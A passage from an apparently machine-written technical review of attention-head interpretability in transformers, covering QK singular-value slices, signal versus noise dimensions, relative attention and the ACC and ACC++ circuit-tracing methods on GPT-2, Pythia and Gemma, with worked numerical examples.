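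Franco and colleagues prove a version of this for fixed features and a single pair of interest. They assume that each token is a sum of randomly chosen features, all at full strength, and that the features span the whole space. Let $\Sigma_A = \sum_i a_i a_i^\top$ for the query features, and define $\Sigma_B$ in the same way for the key features. The attention loss then has exactly one minimum,

$$\Omega^\star = \alpha\,(\Sigma_A^{-1}a_1)(\Sigma_B^{-1}b_1)^\top$$

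for some positive number $\alpha$. This matrix has a single slice. Its directions are not quite the features themselves, because multiplying by $\Sigma_A^{-1}$ tilts the query direction away from other features that overlap with $a_1$. Statisticians call this *whitening*.

For example, take the query features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with the first as the feature of interest. Then

$$\Sigma_A = \begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&1.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_A^{-1}a_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.82\\-0.24\end{pmatrix}$$

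The slice's query direction is about 16 degrees away from the first feature. Along this direction, the readings for the three features are 0.82, −0.24 and 0.30, compared with 1, 0 and 0.6 along (1, 0). The tilt reduces the false reading from the third feature from 60% to 37% of the true reading, but introduces a small negative reading from the second.

The tilt disappears when the features are *isotropic*, meaning they spread evenly over all directions. For $n$ features of length one in $m$ dimensions, $\Sigma_A$ is then $n/m$ times the identity matrix, and the slice's directions match $a_1$ and $b_1$ exactly. Opposite pairs on every axis are isotropic, and so are three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane.

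The proof's intended target is a matrix that scores 1 for the pair of interest and 0 for every other pair, but generally no such matrix exists when there are more features than dimensions. The proof therefore uses the best least-squares approximation to this target, which already has the whitened form. It then shows that training must recover that matrix. The loss is lowest only if the head's attention weights equal the target weights on every input, so for each query the head's scores and the target's scores can differ only by a constant. Subtracting one key's score from another's removes the constant, and since random tokens cover every direction, the head's matrix must equal the target matrix. The theorem therefore rules out any other solution, but the whitened form comes from the choice of target.

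A further theorem covers features that are only nearly isotropic. Write

$$\Sigma_A = \frac{n}{m}(I + E_A), \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{n}{m}(I + E_B)$$

and let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the operator norms of the two error matrices, which measure how far the most crowded or emptiest direction is from an even share. If both are below 1/2, and if $\tau = 4\varepsilon_A\varepsilon_B + 2\varepsilon_A + 2\varepsilon_B$ is below 1, then the angle $\theta$ between each slice direction and its feature satisfies

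$$\sin\theta < \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

If both errors are 0.05, the angle is at most about 15 degrees. If both are above roughly 0.11, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the angle.

These results say nothing about why the features themselves move to right angles. For that, Franco and colleagues keep $\Omega$ fixed and let the features move. They assume two pairs of interest, the first of which already matches the strongest slice, and add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(b_1\cdot b_2)^2$ for overlap between the two key features. At the lowest total loss,

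$$|b_1\cdot b_2| \le \sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra attention loss that comes from keeping the two features at right angles. If there is no extra loss, the best arrangement has them exactly at right angles.

Because the theorem assumes a penalty on overlap, it mainly shows that the attention loss need not prevent features from settling at right angles. Franco and colleagues suggest that features move to right angles because this reduces reconstruction error. That can't be the whole explanation, because without the head, reconstruction error alone left every feature directly opposite another. Presumably the attention loss contributes too, since an opposite feature in the query token would lower the head's score.

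### Features in GPT-2 are far from isotropic

Franco and colleagues estimated $\varepsilon_A$ in GPT-2, using the directions from a sparse autoencoder in place of the unknown true features. It ranged from 10 to 55 across layers. A value of 55 means the most crowded direction has 56 times its even share of the features. The theorem on approximate alignment requires a value below 1/2, so it doesn't apply to any of these layers.

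To test whether slice directions still align with features, they froze the toy model's features, made them increasingly uneven over the range found in GPT-2, and trained only the head. Even close to the top of that range, the average cosine between slice directions and features stayed above 0.75, much better than the theorem guarantees. But at a cosine of 0.75, the angle between them is 41 degrees, and almost half of the slice direction's squared length is perpendicular to the feature.

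Multiplying the slice direction by $\Sigma_A$ reverses the whitening, which improved the match considerably. In the theorem's setting, $\Sigma_A$ is proportional to the covariance of the token vectors, so one could estimate it without knowing the features. In a language model the estimate would be rougher, because real features differ in how often they occur and how strong they are.

Uneven features also raise the more basic worry that some slices may not correspond to any particular feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some slices in real models may instead follow what they call *cone directions*, which are over-represented among the features. They reply that slices often have an interpretable meaning, so many of them probably aren't cone directions. This is reasonable but not strong evidence, since a direction that mixes several related features can have a plausible label too.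 They did not examine the features of real models directly. Their evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia is that a few slices account for most of a head's attention to a given token, as alignment predicts.

### A head with more pairs than dimensions

In the experiments above, the head had at least as many dimensions as pairs of interest. Franco and colleagues also tested a five-dimensional head with five to ten pairs, whose target scores decreased in equal steps. The pairs with the highest targets still got a slice each. All the others were on the weakest slice, so with ten pairs, about six shared it. The same happened in a ten-dimensional head with up to 20 pairs.

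Here is a small example of what goes wrong. Suppose a head has two slices, with strengths 6 and 3, and three pairs to match: a pronoun should attend to a name, a closing bracket to an opening bracket, and a verb to its subject. The first pair has the strong slice to itself. The other two share the weak one, where both bracket features have a component of 1, and the verb and subject features have a component of 0.8. The scores are

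| Feature in the query token | Name | Opening bracket | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Closing bracket | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Verb | 0 | 2.4 | 1.92 |

The verb scores higher with the opening bracket than with its subject. If these were the only two candidates, softmax would give the bracket 62% of the attention and the subject 38%.

Different positive components wouldn't help. On a single slice, the score is the strength times the query token's component times the key token's component, so every query feature with a positive component ranks the keys in the same order. Because the closing bracket and the verb need opposite orders, at least one of them can't give the right key the highest score.

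Opposite signs help. If the closing and opening brackets have components of +1, and the verb and subject have components of −1, both correct pairs score 3 and both incorrect pairs score −3, and softmax gives little weight to negative scores. Two features can share one dimension of a layer in much the same way, and the weakness is the same. A query token that contains both features at equal strength has a component of zero and matches nothing. Opposite signs also work for only two pairs. With three pairs on one slice, at least two must have the same sign, and the head will confuse them. Franco and colleagues plotted only the absolute values of the cosines, so it isn't clear whether their model used opposite signs, but with six pairs on one slice, some confusion was unavoidable.

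A separate toy model supports the idea that features start sharing dimensions when a head has too few to keep them separate. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) trains a head to match two hidden variables, each spanning several dimensions. When the head had enough dimensions for both, it kept them separate and split each into independent components. When it didn't, it compressed both into fewer dimensions, and the two variables interacted in the attention scores. The paper leaves open how often this happens in real models and how to interpret the features when it does.

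If real heads behave like the overloaded toy head, their strong slices should be easy to interpret, but their weakest ones may be mixtures. This could be a practical problem, because in Pythia the slices that contribute most to a head's attention are often among its weakest.

### How many relations can a head or a layer hold?

A head does not have to use one slice per pair. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studies a simpler task in which each token contains exactly one item from a list. A *relation* is an ordered pair of items in which the first should attend to the second. The attention layer must score every relation above some threshold and every other pair below it.

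Suppose first that each item has its own dimension in the stream and attends to one other item. Each item's key is a random list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and its query is a copy of the key of the item it should attend to. A correct pair then scores exactly $d$, because its query and key are identical. An incorrect pair scores a sum of $d$ random signs, which is typically around $\sqrt d$ in size. In a head with 64 dimensions, these scores are 64 and about 8. The number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items, so one head can store far more relations than it has dimensions.

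The SVD would be of little use for reading such a head. The slices would have nearly equal strengths, and each would mix all the items, so no slice would match a feature even though the head worked perfectly.

This code depends on each token containing only one item. If the query token and the key token each contained ten, the score would include about a hundred unwanted terms. In a 64-dimensional head, these would typically add up to around 80, more than the 64 from a correct pair. The toy tokens of Franco and colleagues contain many features at once, which may partly explain why their head gave each pair its own slice. How a real head shares its dimensions probably depends on how many of the features it responds to tend to occur in the same token.

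Adler also proves a lower limit for a whole layer. Let there be $n$ items, $r$ relations and $m$ dimensions in the stream, and let $K$ be the layer's total number of key dimensions, added up over its heads. To be able to store any set of $r$ relations, the layer needs

$$K \;\ge\; \text{order of}\;\; \frac{r}{m}\,\log\frac{n^2}{r}$$

The simplest proof counts the bits in the $2mK$ numbers that make up the query and key weights, much like the proof of Adler and Shavit's limit on computing in superposition. A second proof doesn't need the assumption about bits, but it requires a fixed gap between the scores of correct and incorrect pairs.

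When there are more items than stream dimensions, the items interfere. In Adler's construction, this interference grows with the number of items a head handles. A single head that handles all $n$ items needs on the order of $(n/m)^2\log n$ dimensions. Splitting the items among $n/m$ heads reduces the total to around $(n/m)\log n$, which matches the lower bound when each item has one target. Adler notes that a different single-head design might need fewer dimensions.

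The construction for many heads takes the highest score from any head. This makes it easier to analyse than a real layer. With softmax in each head, it needs another factor of $\log n$, because the correct score must be far enough above the others to get nearly all of the attention.

Adler then trained such layers, still using the highest score, on up to 512 items in 16 to 64 dimensions. The smallest total that worked was about $1.19\,(n\log n)/m$, close to the prediction. The best designs used many narrow heads, with a median of 11 dimensions.

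A more realistic test used a full transformer layer and the token vectors of GPT-2 small. Adler assigned each of 6,144 common tokens a random partner that the layer had to learn. Each input contained 16 pairs of tokens, with each pair stored as the sum of two vectors. Given a query token, the layer had to find the pair that contained its partner and output the other token in that pair. Although the layer never needed to attend to more than one place, accuracy with a single head stalled at about 81%, and some runs with 256 or more key dimensions failed completely. With several heads and 512 key dimensions in total, accuracy was close to perfect.

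The formula from the smaller experiments would predict only around 100 dimensions for this many tokens, so it is probably too optimistic for real layers. Even so, the trained layer stored 6,144 relations with at most 512 slices, so most of them must have shared slices.

Some heads in language models may do a similar task. The duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, for example, have to match repeated names. GPT-2 small handles far more than 64 names, so a head with 64 slices can't use a separate slice for each one. It could match names by a few broader features, each with its own slice, in which case a few slices should account for most of the score for a given pair of tokens. If it instead spreads every name over many slices, the score should come from many small contributions.

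## How are a head's signal dimensions separated from its noise dimensions?

An attention score is a sum over the head's slices, so anyone with the weights and the two token vectors can calculate each slice's contribution. Deciding which contributions matter is harder. In GPT-2 small, for example, most of a head's 64 slices make a nonzero contribution for a typical pair of tokens.

Earlier studies found heads that need only a few dimensions for a particular job. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied heads in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that pick out the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They could compress these heads' queries and keys to a few dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary answer letters, but the compressed version only partly explained the heads when the labels were random.

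In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for directions that one head in GPT-2 writes and a later head reads. They replaced the outputs of some earlier heads with directions taken from the weights alone, scaled up or down. One direction for inhibition and two for duplicate tokens let them finely control which name a name mover head avoided. Random heads and other components of the same weight matrices did not have this effect.

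In both studies, the researchers started with heads they already suspected of doing something specific. In 2024, Franco and Crovella proposed a rule for separating signal from noise for any head and any pair of tokens.

### Splitting one attention score

For a query token with vector $x$ and a key token with vector $y$, slice $k$ contributes

$$c_k = (u_k\cdot x)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot y)$$

and the attention score is $c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{64}$. If the score is positive, the rule looks for the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The slices in that set are the noise dimensions for this pair of tokens, and the remaining slices are the signal dimensions.

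Suppose a head has only six slices, with contributions of 9, 4, 2.5, 1.5, −1.8 and −2.4. The attention score is 12.8. The last four terms add up to −0.2, so they can all be noise. Any set of five terms has a positive sum, so four is the most we can discard. The signal is 9 and 4, which add up to 13, slightly more than the full score.

We can get the same answer more quickly by adding the contributions from largest to smallest and stopping when the total reaches the full score, 12.8. This works because if the noise adds up to zero or less, the signal must add up to at least the full score. The largest contribution, 9, is too small, but adding the next, 4, brings the total to 13.

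Noise terms can still be large. In the example, the 2.5 is more than half as large as the 4. Negative contributions always count as noise, however large they are. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that this is a limitation because strongly negative terms help determine when a head does *not* attend to a token.

The rule can also make random numbers look sparse. Suppose the 64 contributions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum typically has a magnitude of around 8. When the sum is +8, the four or five largest draws are usually enough to reach it, because the positive and negative draws mostly cancel. A low count of signal slices therefore doesn't by itself show that a head concentrates its work in a few dimensions.

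### Which slices GPT-2 uses

Franco and Crovella applied the rule to GPT-2 small on 256 IOI sentences, looking at cases where a head *fires*, meaning that it puts at least half of its attention on one key token. The counts mentioned earlier were usually 20 slices or fewer, and often just two or three. They were also small on the first 21 tokens of 256 ordinary texts, so low counts are not peculiar to the IOI task.

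The heads differed in ways that fit their roles in the circuit. (Pairs such as (8,6) give the layer and head, counted from zero.) The previous-token head (4,11) relied mainly on a single slice, which is plausible if one direction is enough to mark adjacent positions. The S-inhibition head (8,6) consistently used about six. The name mover (9,9) used more, with 12 slices appearing in at least 100 firings. Franco and Crovella projected each token's vector onto the space spanned by those 12 key directions, and the length of the projection cleanly separated names from other words.

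The duplicate-token head (3,0) used a broad set of slices, as we would expect if it matches names by comparing them across most of its dimensions rather than by a few broad features. Dividing such a head's dimensions into a few signal dimensions and many noise dimensions isn't very useful.

When these heads were not firing, a small and consistent but completely different set of slices again accounted for the score. So the same slice can be signal for one pair of tokens and noise for another.

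The consistency across sentences is weaker evidence than it might seem. IOI sentences are very similar, so the token vectors at corresponding positions probably are too. Similar vectors would give similar contributions in any fixed set of directions, whether or not those directions mean anything.

### Tracing the signal to earlier heads

The stream vector at each token is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so we can divide the signal among them. Let $S$ be the set of signal slices, and let $o$ be what an earlier head wrote at the query token, rescaled to account for normalisation. That head's contribution to the score is

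$$\sum_{k\in S}(u_k\cdot o)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot y)$$

For an earlier head that wrote at the key token, one uses the key directions in the same way.

Franco and Crovella started from the three name mover heads. For each firing, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that together supplied at least 70% of the contributions. If one of those heads was also firing from the token where it wrote, they repeated the procedure for that firing. The method requires one run of the model per sentence and no contrasting inputs.

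When the sum included all 64 slices, many earlier heads appeared to contribute a lot to the name movers, and the known S-inhibition heads did not stand out. Restricting the sum to the signal slices made (8,6) stand out for both name movers examined, and (7,3) and (7,9) also appeared as contributors to (9,9).

This filtering can hide real contributions, however. Suppose three components wrote the query token in the six-slice example:

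| Component | Through signal slices | Through noise slices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All three | 13 | −0.2 | 12.8 |

The trace keeps A and B, which supply 12 of the 13 units of signal, and drops C. Yet removing C would lower the score by 6, more than removing A or B would. This can happen because the noise slices cancel in the total, but not necessarily for each component.

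Franco and Crovella compared their traces with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching. Only 16 of the 26 heads in that circuit could appear in a trace that starts at the name movers. Franco and Crovella kept only the connections that appeared in more than 170 of their 256 traces, which left 21 heads, and 11 of these were among the 16. This gives a *precision* of 0.52 (11 of 21) and a *recall* of 0.69 (11 of 16).

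The other ten heads could be errors or heads that the earlier study missed. The fuller trace includes some plausible candidates for missed heads, such as head (2,8), which attends to the verb "gave" and feeds both the previous-token head (4,11) and the S-inhibition head (8,6). The trace also shows several parallel routes between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and where earlier heads write to the correct name, which the patching study had not established. Franco and Crovella also tested whether changing the signal slices affects the model's answer more than changing random ones.

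### Relative attention

A large attention score doesn't guarantee a large attention weight, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. If component C in the table raised every key token's score by 6, removing it would leave the attention weights unchanged. The 2024 rule doesn't account for this because it is applied to one score at a time.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced the score with a quantity called *relative attention*. For key token $j$ out of $m$, with attention scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$, it is

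$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}s_i$$

This is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Because it is linear, it still splits exactly into one term per slice. Here is an example with three slices, where the head attends to "Mary":

| Slice | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Score for "store" | Relative attention on "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
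| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | −3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

Under the 2024 rule, slices 1 and 2 are signal and slice 3 is noise. But slice 1 adds the same amount to all three tokens' scores, so it has no effect on where the head attends. Slice 3 lowers the score of "Mary", but it lowers the other two scores more. With relative attention, slices 2 and 3 are the signal.

If softmax gives a token more than an even share of the attention, $1/m$, the token's relative attention must be positive, because the exponential of its score exceeds the average exponential of the other scores. That average is at least the exponential of their average score.

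A token can have positive relative attention and still get less than an even share of the attention. Suppose the scores, after division by 8, are 2, 3 and −5. The first token's relative attention is 2 − (−1) = 3, but it gets only 27% of the attention. The third token's very low score pulls the average of the second and third scores down to −1, even though that token has almost no effect on the softmax.

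The 2025 work uses relative attention to solve what it calls the *attention-causal communication* (ACC) problem. As Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the work, define it, the task is to find the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written there. The method has two steps:

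1. Find the smallest set of slices whose contributions add up to the full relative attention.
2. Within those slices, find the smallest set of earlier components whose contributions add up to the full relative attention.

Removing those contributions brings relative attention to zero or below, so the token can't keep more than an even share of attention. The method gives a separate circuit for each sentence, and the poster reports that these circuits match published ones about as well as circuits from patching methods do. It also identifies *control signals*, which make heads attend to a default token, known as an *attention sink*.

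### Does sparseness come from training?

Even with relative attention, cancellation could partly explain a low count of signal slices. Franco and colleagues ran a better test on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They fed an IOI sentence to 130 copies of the model saved throughout its training, and split the relative attention of the heads that an earlier study had placed in Pythia's IOI circuit.

To measure sparseness they used

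$$S = \frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k c_k^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of slices. $S$ is 1 if all contributions are equally large and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero, so lower values mean more sparseness. The six contributions in the first example give 0.65. Since $S$ ignores signs, cancellation between positive and negative terms cannot lower it.

As expected, $S$ in the toy model was lowest when the tokens contained one pair of features that the head had learned to match, somewhat higher with two pairs, and much higher with none.

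In Pythia, the average value of $S$ fell during training. Early in training, many slices made contributions of similar size. By the end, a few slices dominated in most heads, though not all. The number of slices needed to reach the full relative attention also fell, and was typically between one and four.

As a control, the experimenters randomly rotated the query and key directions but kept the slice strengths unchanged. With this change, $S$ no longer fell during training, so the decomposition does not look sparse merely because a few slices are much stronger than the rest. This result is also the best evidence that cancellation alone does not explain the low counts of signal slices in trained models.

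The control doesn't show that each dominant slice represents a feature. A slice that follows one of the cone directions described earlier could also make large contributions, and a random rotation would remove those too.

The largest contributions in Pythia often came from some of the weakest slices. This is possible because a slice's contribution depends on the two tokens as well as on its strength. A slice of strength 10 contributes only 0.2 if the tokens' components along it are 0.1 and 0.2, while a slice of strength 1 contributes 12 if they are 4 and 3. A common way to simplify a matrix is to keep only its strongest slices, but for these heads that could delete most of the signal.

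### ACC++

The 2025 method chooses slices, then components, and treats everything a chosen component writes into the chosen slices as one signal. If component A writes mainly along slice 1 and component B mainly along slice 2, the method still reports both slices for both components. Its linear substitute for softmax also gives too much weight to tokens that receive almost no attention.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ACC++. It treats every combination of a slice and an earlier component, including MLPs and token embeddings as well as heads, as a separate candidate. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 118 components before it, so there are around 7,500 candidates on the query side and as many on the key side.

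ACC++ first ranks the candidates with Integrated Gradients, a standard method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount that candidate $i$ adds to key token $j$'s score after division by 8. Let $p_j(t)$ be the attention weight that token $j$ would get if we multiplied all the scores by $t$. Candidate $i$'s share of the attention on token $s$ is then

$$a_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is}-\sum_j p_j(t)\,c_{ij}\Big)\,dt$$

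The bracket compares what the candidate adds to token $s$'s score with the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' scores, so a candidate that raises every score equally gets zero. A candidate that lowers the score of a token with hardly any attention gets little credit, although relative attention would have counted it like any other. The shares of all candidates add up to the token's attention weight minus an even share.

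ACC++ then removes candidates one at a time, starting with the largest share, and recalculates the real softmax after each removal. It stops when the attention on token $s$ falls below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 times an even share. The removed candidates are the signals. ACC++ does not update the ranking as it removes candidates, so this set may not be the smallest possible.

To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from components that directly affect the model's answer and repeats this for every head it reaches. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from the 2025 method. The averages per sentence on the IOI task are:

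| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the remaining signals use a single slice. The smaller circuits agree with published reference circuits about as well as the larger ones did, which suggests that many of the discarded connections were unimportant.

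Franco and colleagues attribute the smaller circuits to more precise candidates and the use of the real softmax. The threshold probably contributes too. Suppose a query token can attend to 15 tokens. One scores 5 after division by 8 and the rest score 0, so that token gets 91% of the attention. Six candidates supply its score: 3, 1.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 2.5 times an even share, or 17%, ACC++ stops after removing the two largest, because the attention has fallen to 14%. The 2025 method needs all six to account for the full relative attention. With an even share as its threshold, ACC++ would also need all six.

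The four small contributors in this example raise the score, but ACC++ leaves them out of the circuit because the attention falls below the threshold even when they aren't removed. A connection can therefore have an effect even if it isn't in the circuit.

ACC++ also simplifies the analysis of models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia and Gemma. The 2025 method needed a different QK matrix for each distance between two tokens. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors first, so each head has one matrix and one set of slices. However, if both tokens move by the same number of positions, the way their score splits among the slices can change, even though the score stays the same.

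ACC++ records that an MLP wrote a signal but does not trace what caused the MLP to write it, which leaves a gap in the circuits.

### Do the signals mean anything?

To test whether the signals are interpretable, Franco and colleagues collected tens of thousands of them from 100 IOI sentences in each of three models. Each signal belongs to only one side of the attention calculation, so they paired it with the direction on the other side that produces the highest score. They then searched ordinary text for token pairs that strongly matched this combination and asked a language model to describe what the examples had in common. To check the description, they gave it to a language model with a mix of matching and random examples and asked which examples fit the description.

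A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted matching examples significantly more often than random ones, after correction for the large number of tests.

| Model | Signals tested | Judged interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

This test is fairly easy to pass, since a description only has to be somewhat better than chance. The paper says the test is meant to separate consistent signals from noise, not to measure how good the descriptions are. For comparison, it cites a median accuracy of 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier study. The share of interpretable signals was also lowest in the largest model, which is discouraging for using the method on much larger ones.

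Some of the descriptions nevertheless help to explain how the circuit works. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the name to be predicted came first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". The S-inhibition head (8,6) writes a matching signal at "to", so the name mover (9,9) attends to "Kelly". When the name to be predicted comes first, this signal would point to the wrong name, and the name mover relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure.

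In the two cases, (9,9) receives signals at "to" that point in partly opposite directions. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same heads for translated sentences, but often with different signals. The signal dimensions we find for a head on one kind of sentence may therefore be a poor guide to those it uses on another.

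## Are the noise dimensions of a head inert?

A head's noise dimensions are inert only in a narrow sense: their contributions to one attention score roughly cancel. The same dimensions can raise the score for another pair of tokens, decide which of two tokens the head attends to, or carry information that other components use. Someone who calls a dimension inert could mean any of the following:

| Case | Effect on this head's score | Does it hold for every input? |
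|---|---|---|
| The direction is in the null space of the QK matrix | None | Yes, if the normalisation scale stays fixed |
| Other slices cancel the slice's contribution | Nonzero, but offset | No, it depends on both tokens |
| The tokens have almost no component along the slice's directions | Close to zero | No, another task may use the slice |
| The QK matrix doesn't read the direction, but the OV matrix, another head or an MLP does | None, although the model's output may change | Yes for the score, but the effect elsewhere depends on the input |

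From a head's weights alone, we can identify only its null space, the set of directions it can't read. Even then, the head may read a direction in a key token that it can't read in the query token.

The noise dimensions are among the 64 or so dimensions that the head reads, not in its null space, so whether they have an effect always depends on the tokens.

### Signal and noise add separately

Let $S$ be the set of signal slices for a pair of tokens. Split the query vector $x$ into $x_S$, its part along the query directions of those slices, and $x_N$, everything else. Split the key vector $y$ in the same way, using the key directions. The score then has four terms:

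$$x^\top\Omega\,y = x_S^\top\Omega\,y_S + x_S^\top\Omega\,y_N + x_N^\top\Omega\,y_S + x_N^\top\Omega\,y_N$$

The two middle terms would let noise in one token interact with signal in the other, but both are zero. Written out by slices, the first of them is

$$x_S^\top\Omega\,y_N = \sum_k (u_k\cdot x_S)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot y_N)$$

If slice $k$ is in $S$, then $y_N$ has no component along $v_k$. If it isn't, $x_S$ has no component along $u_k$. Every product in the sum is therefore zero, and the same argument works for the other middle term.

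The noise therefore adds to the score exactly the sum of its slices' contributions. In the earlier example, the two signal slices contributed 9 and 4, and the four noise slices contributed 2.5, 1.5, −1.8 and −2.4. The signal added up to 13 and the noise to −0.2, so the score was 12.8. Removing the noise from only one of the two tokens gives 13, just as removing it from both does.

This works only if we split both tokens by the same slices. The 2 by 2 matrix in the introduction gave a score of 20 for the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1). If we split those vectors by coordinate instead, the first coordinates contribute 6, the second coordinates contribute −6, and the cross terms contribute 20. The first two contributions cancel, so the entire score comes from the cross terms.

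The rule for choosing noise also doesn't guarantee that the noise sums to nearly zero. The sum can be negative and almost as large in magnitude as the smallest signal contribution. For example, if the contributions are 10, 9.9 and −9, both positive slices count as signal, and the noise is −9.

### The cancellation depends on the tokens

Suppose the head in the six-slice example compares the same query token with a different key token. The new token has the same components along the first four key directions, but none along the last two. The two negative contributions vanish, so the same four noise slices now add 4 to the score, which rises from 12.8 to 17. If we apply the rule to this new pair, the third and fourth slices count as signal.

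The head's weights are the same in both cases. If we had deleted the four noise slices from the QK matrix after looking only at the first token, both tokens would score 13 and the head could not distinguish them. With all six slices, the second token would get 63% of the attention if these two tokens were the only candidates.

### Noise can decide where a head attends

Softmax compares scores, so a slice can matter through its effect on rival tokens. Suppose the first key token is "Mary", with a score of 12.8. Its only rival, "John", has the same contributions except that the sixth slice contributes −20:

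| Slice | Contribution for "Mary" | Contribution for "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (signal for "Mary") | 13 | 13 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | −2.4 | −20 |
| Score | 12.8 | −4.8 |

After division by 8, these scores give "Mary" 90% of the attention. If we delete the four noise slices, the score for "Mary" barely changes, but both names now score 13 and get 50% each. The sixth slice counted as noise for "Mary", but it was the only reason "Mary" got more attention than the other name. Relative attention, which subtracts the average score of the competing tokens, would identify the sixth slice as the signal.

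If the sixth slice contributed −20 for "Mary" too, it would not affect attention, because adding the same amount $c$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels.

In models like GPT-2, which add constant offsets to queries and keys, one such term is the same for all key tokens on every input. With offsets $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the score is

$$(W_Qx+b_Q)^\top(W_Ky+b_K)$$

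The terms that contain $b_K$ don't depend on the key token $y$, so the key offset can't change the attention weights. For this reason, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) leave such terms out of their analysis in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. A method that splits one score at a time still includes these terms, so some of what it labels as signal may not affect attention.

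### Slices that a head uses when it is not attending

There is some evidence that GPT-2 small has slices like the sixth one. The heads that Franco and Crovella examined used a completely different set of slices when they were not firing, so those slices are noise dimensions when the heads fire.

Franco and Crovella suggest that a head's output depends on the balance between a few strongly positive terms and a few strongly negative ones. If so, removing the negative terms could make the head attend to the wrong tokens while leaving the right token's score almost unchanged. They did not remove those slices to test this. Their definition of firing requires a token to receive at least half of the head's attention, so a head that splits its attention evenly among three tokens does not count as firing on any of them.

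Franco and Crovella's 2024 analysis also leaves out every case where a head attends to the first token, which GPT-2 usually uses as an attention sink when a head has nothing useful to copy. In 2025, they found the control signals for attention sinks in the key token in GPT-2 and in the query token in Gemma-2 2B.

A slice that draws the head's attention to the first token could therefore be useful on almost every sentence and still never count as signal in the 2024 analysis. Removing it might make the head attend to ordinary tokens when it should attend to none of them.

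### Removing and boosting slices in GPT-2

To test whether signal slices affect the model's answer more than other slices do, Franco and Crovella intervened on individual connections in their IOI circuit. For a connection from an earlier head to a later one, they took the part of the earlier head's output that lies along the later head's signal slices. They either subtracted this part (ablation) or added a second copy (boosting). For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of the later head's other slices, chosen at random. They measured how each change affected the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

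Ablating the signal made the model worse at the task for almost all the connections tested, and boosting it generally made the model better. Connections with larger calculated contributions usually had larger effects. The interventions were very small compared with the whole activation vector. After an intervention at the later head's input, the vector's cosine similarity with the original was generally above 0.999, and its length typically changed by less than 1%.

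This is good evidence that the signal slices matter, but the comparison with random slices is a weak test of whether the noise is inert. Franco and Crovella plot the comparison connection by connection, without a summary figure for the random slices. They matched the number of slices but not the size of the change. If the earlier head writes much more along the signal slices, a random intervention changes the vector less, so we would expect it to have a smaller effect anyway.

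Choosing connections from the trace also favours the signal. Component C in the previous section added 1 to a score through signal slices and 5 through noise slices, so ablating the noise would lower the score more than ablating the signal. But an experiment on connections in the trace would not include C, because the trace omits it.

A slice's effect on a head's attention is a separate question from its effect on the model's answer, because a lower attention score doesn't always mean a worse answer. When Franco and Crovella ablated the signals at the input to the name mover (9,6), its attention scores fell as expected, but the model's preference for the right name increased, and it increased more when the scores fell further. They take this as a sign that (9,6) has a different role from the other name movers.

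*Beyond Components* describes an experiment closer to removing the noise outright. It multiplies each slice of a QK matrix by a learned number between 0 and 1, and treats the singular directions of OV matrices and MLPs in a similar way. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_M) + \lambda\sum_k m_k$$

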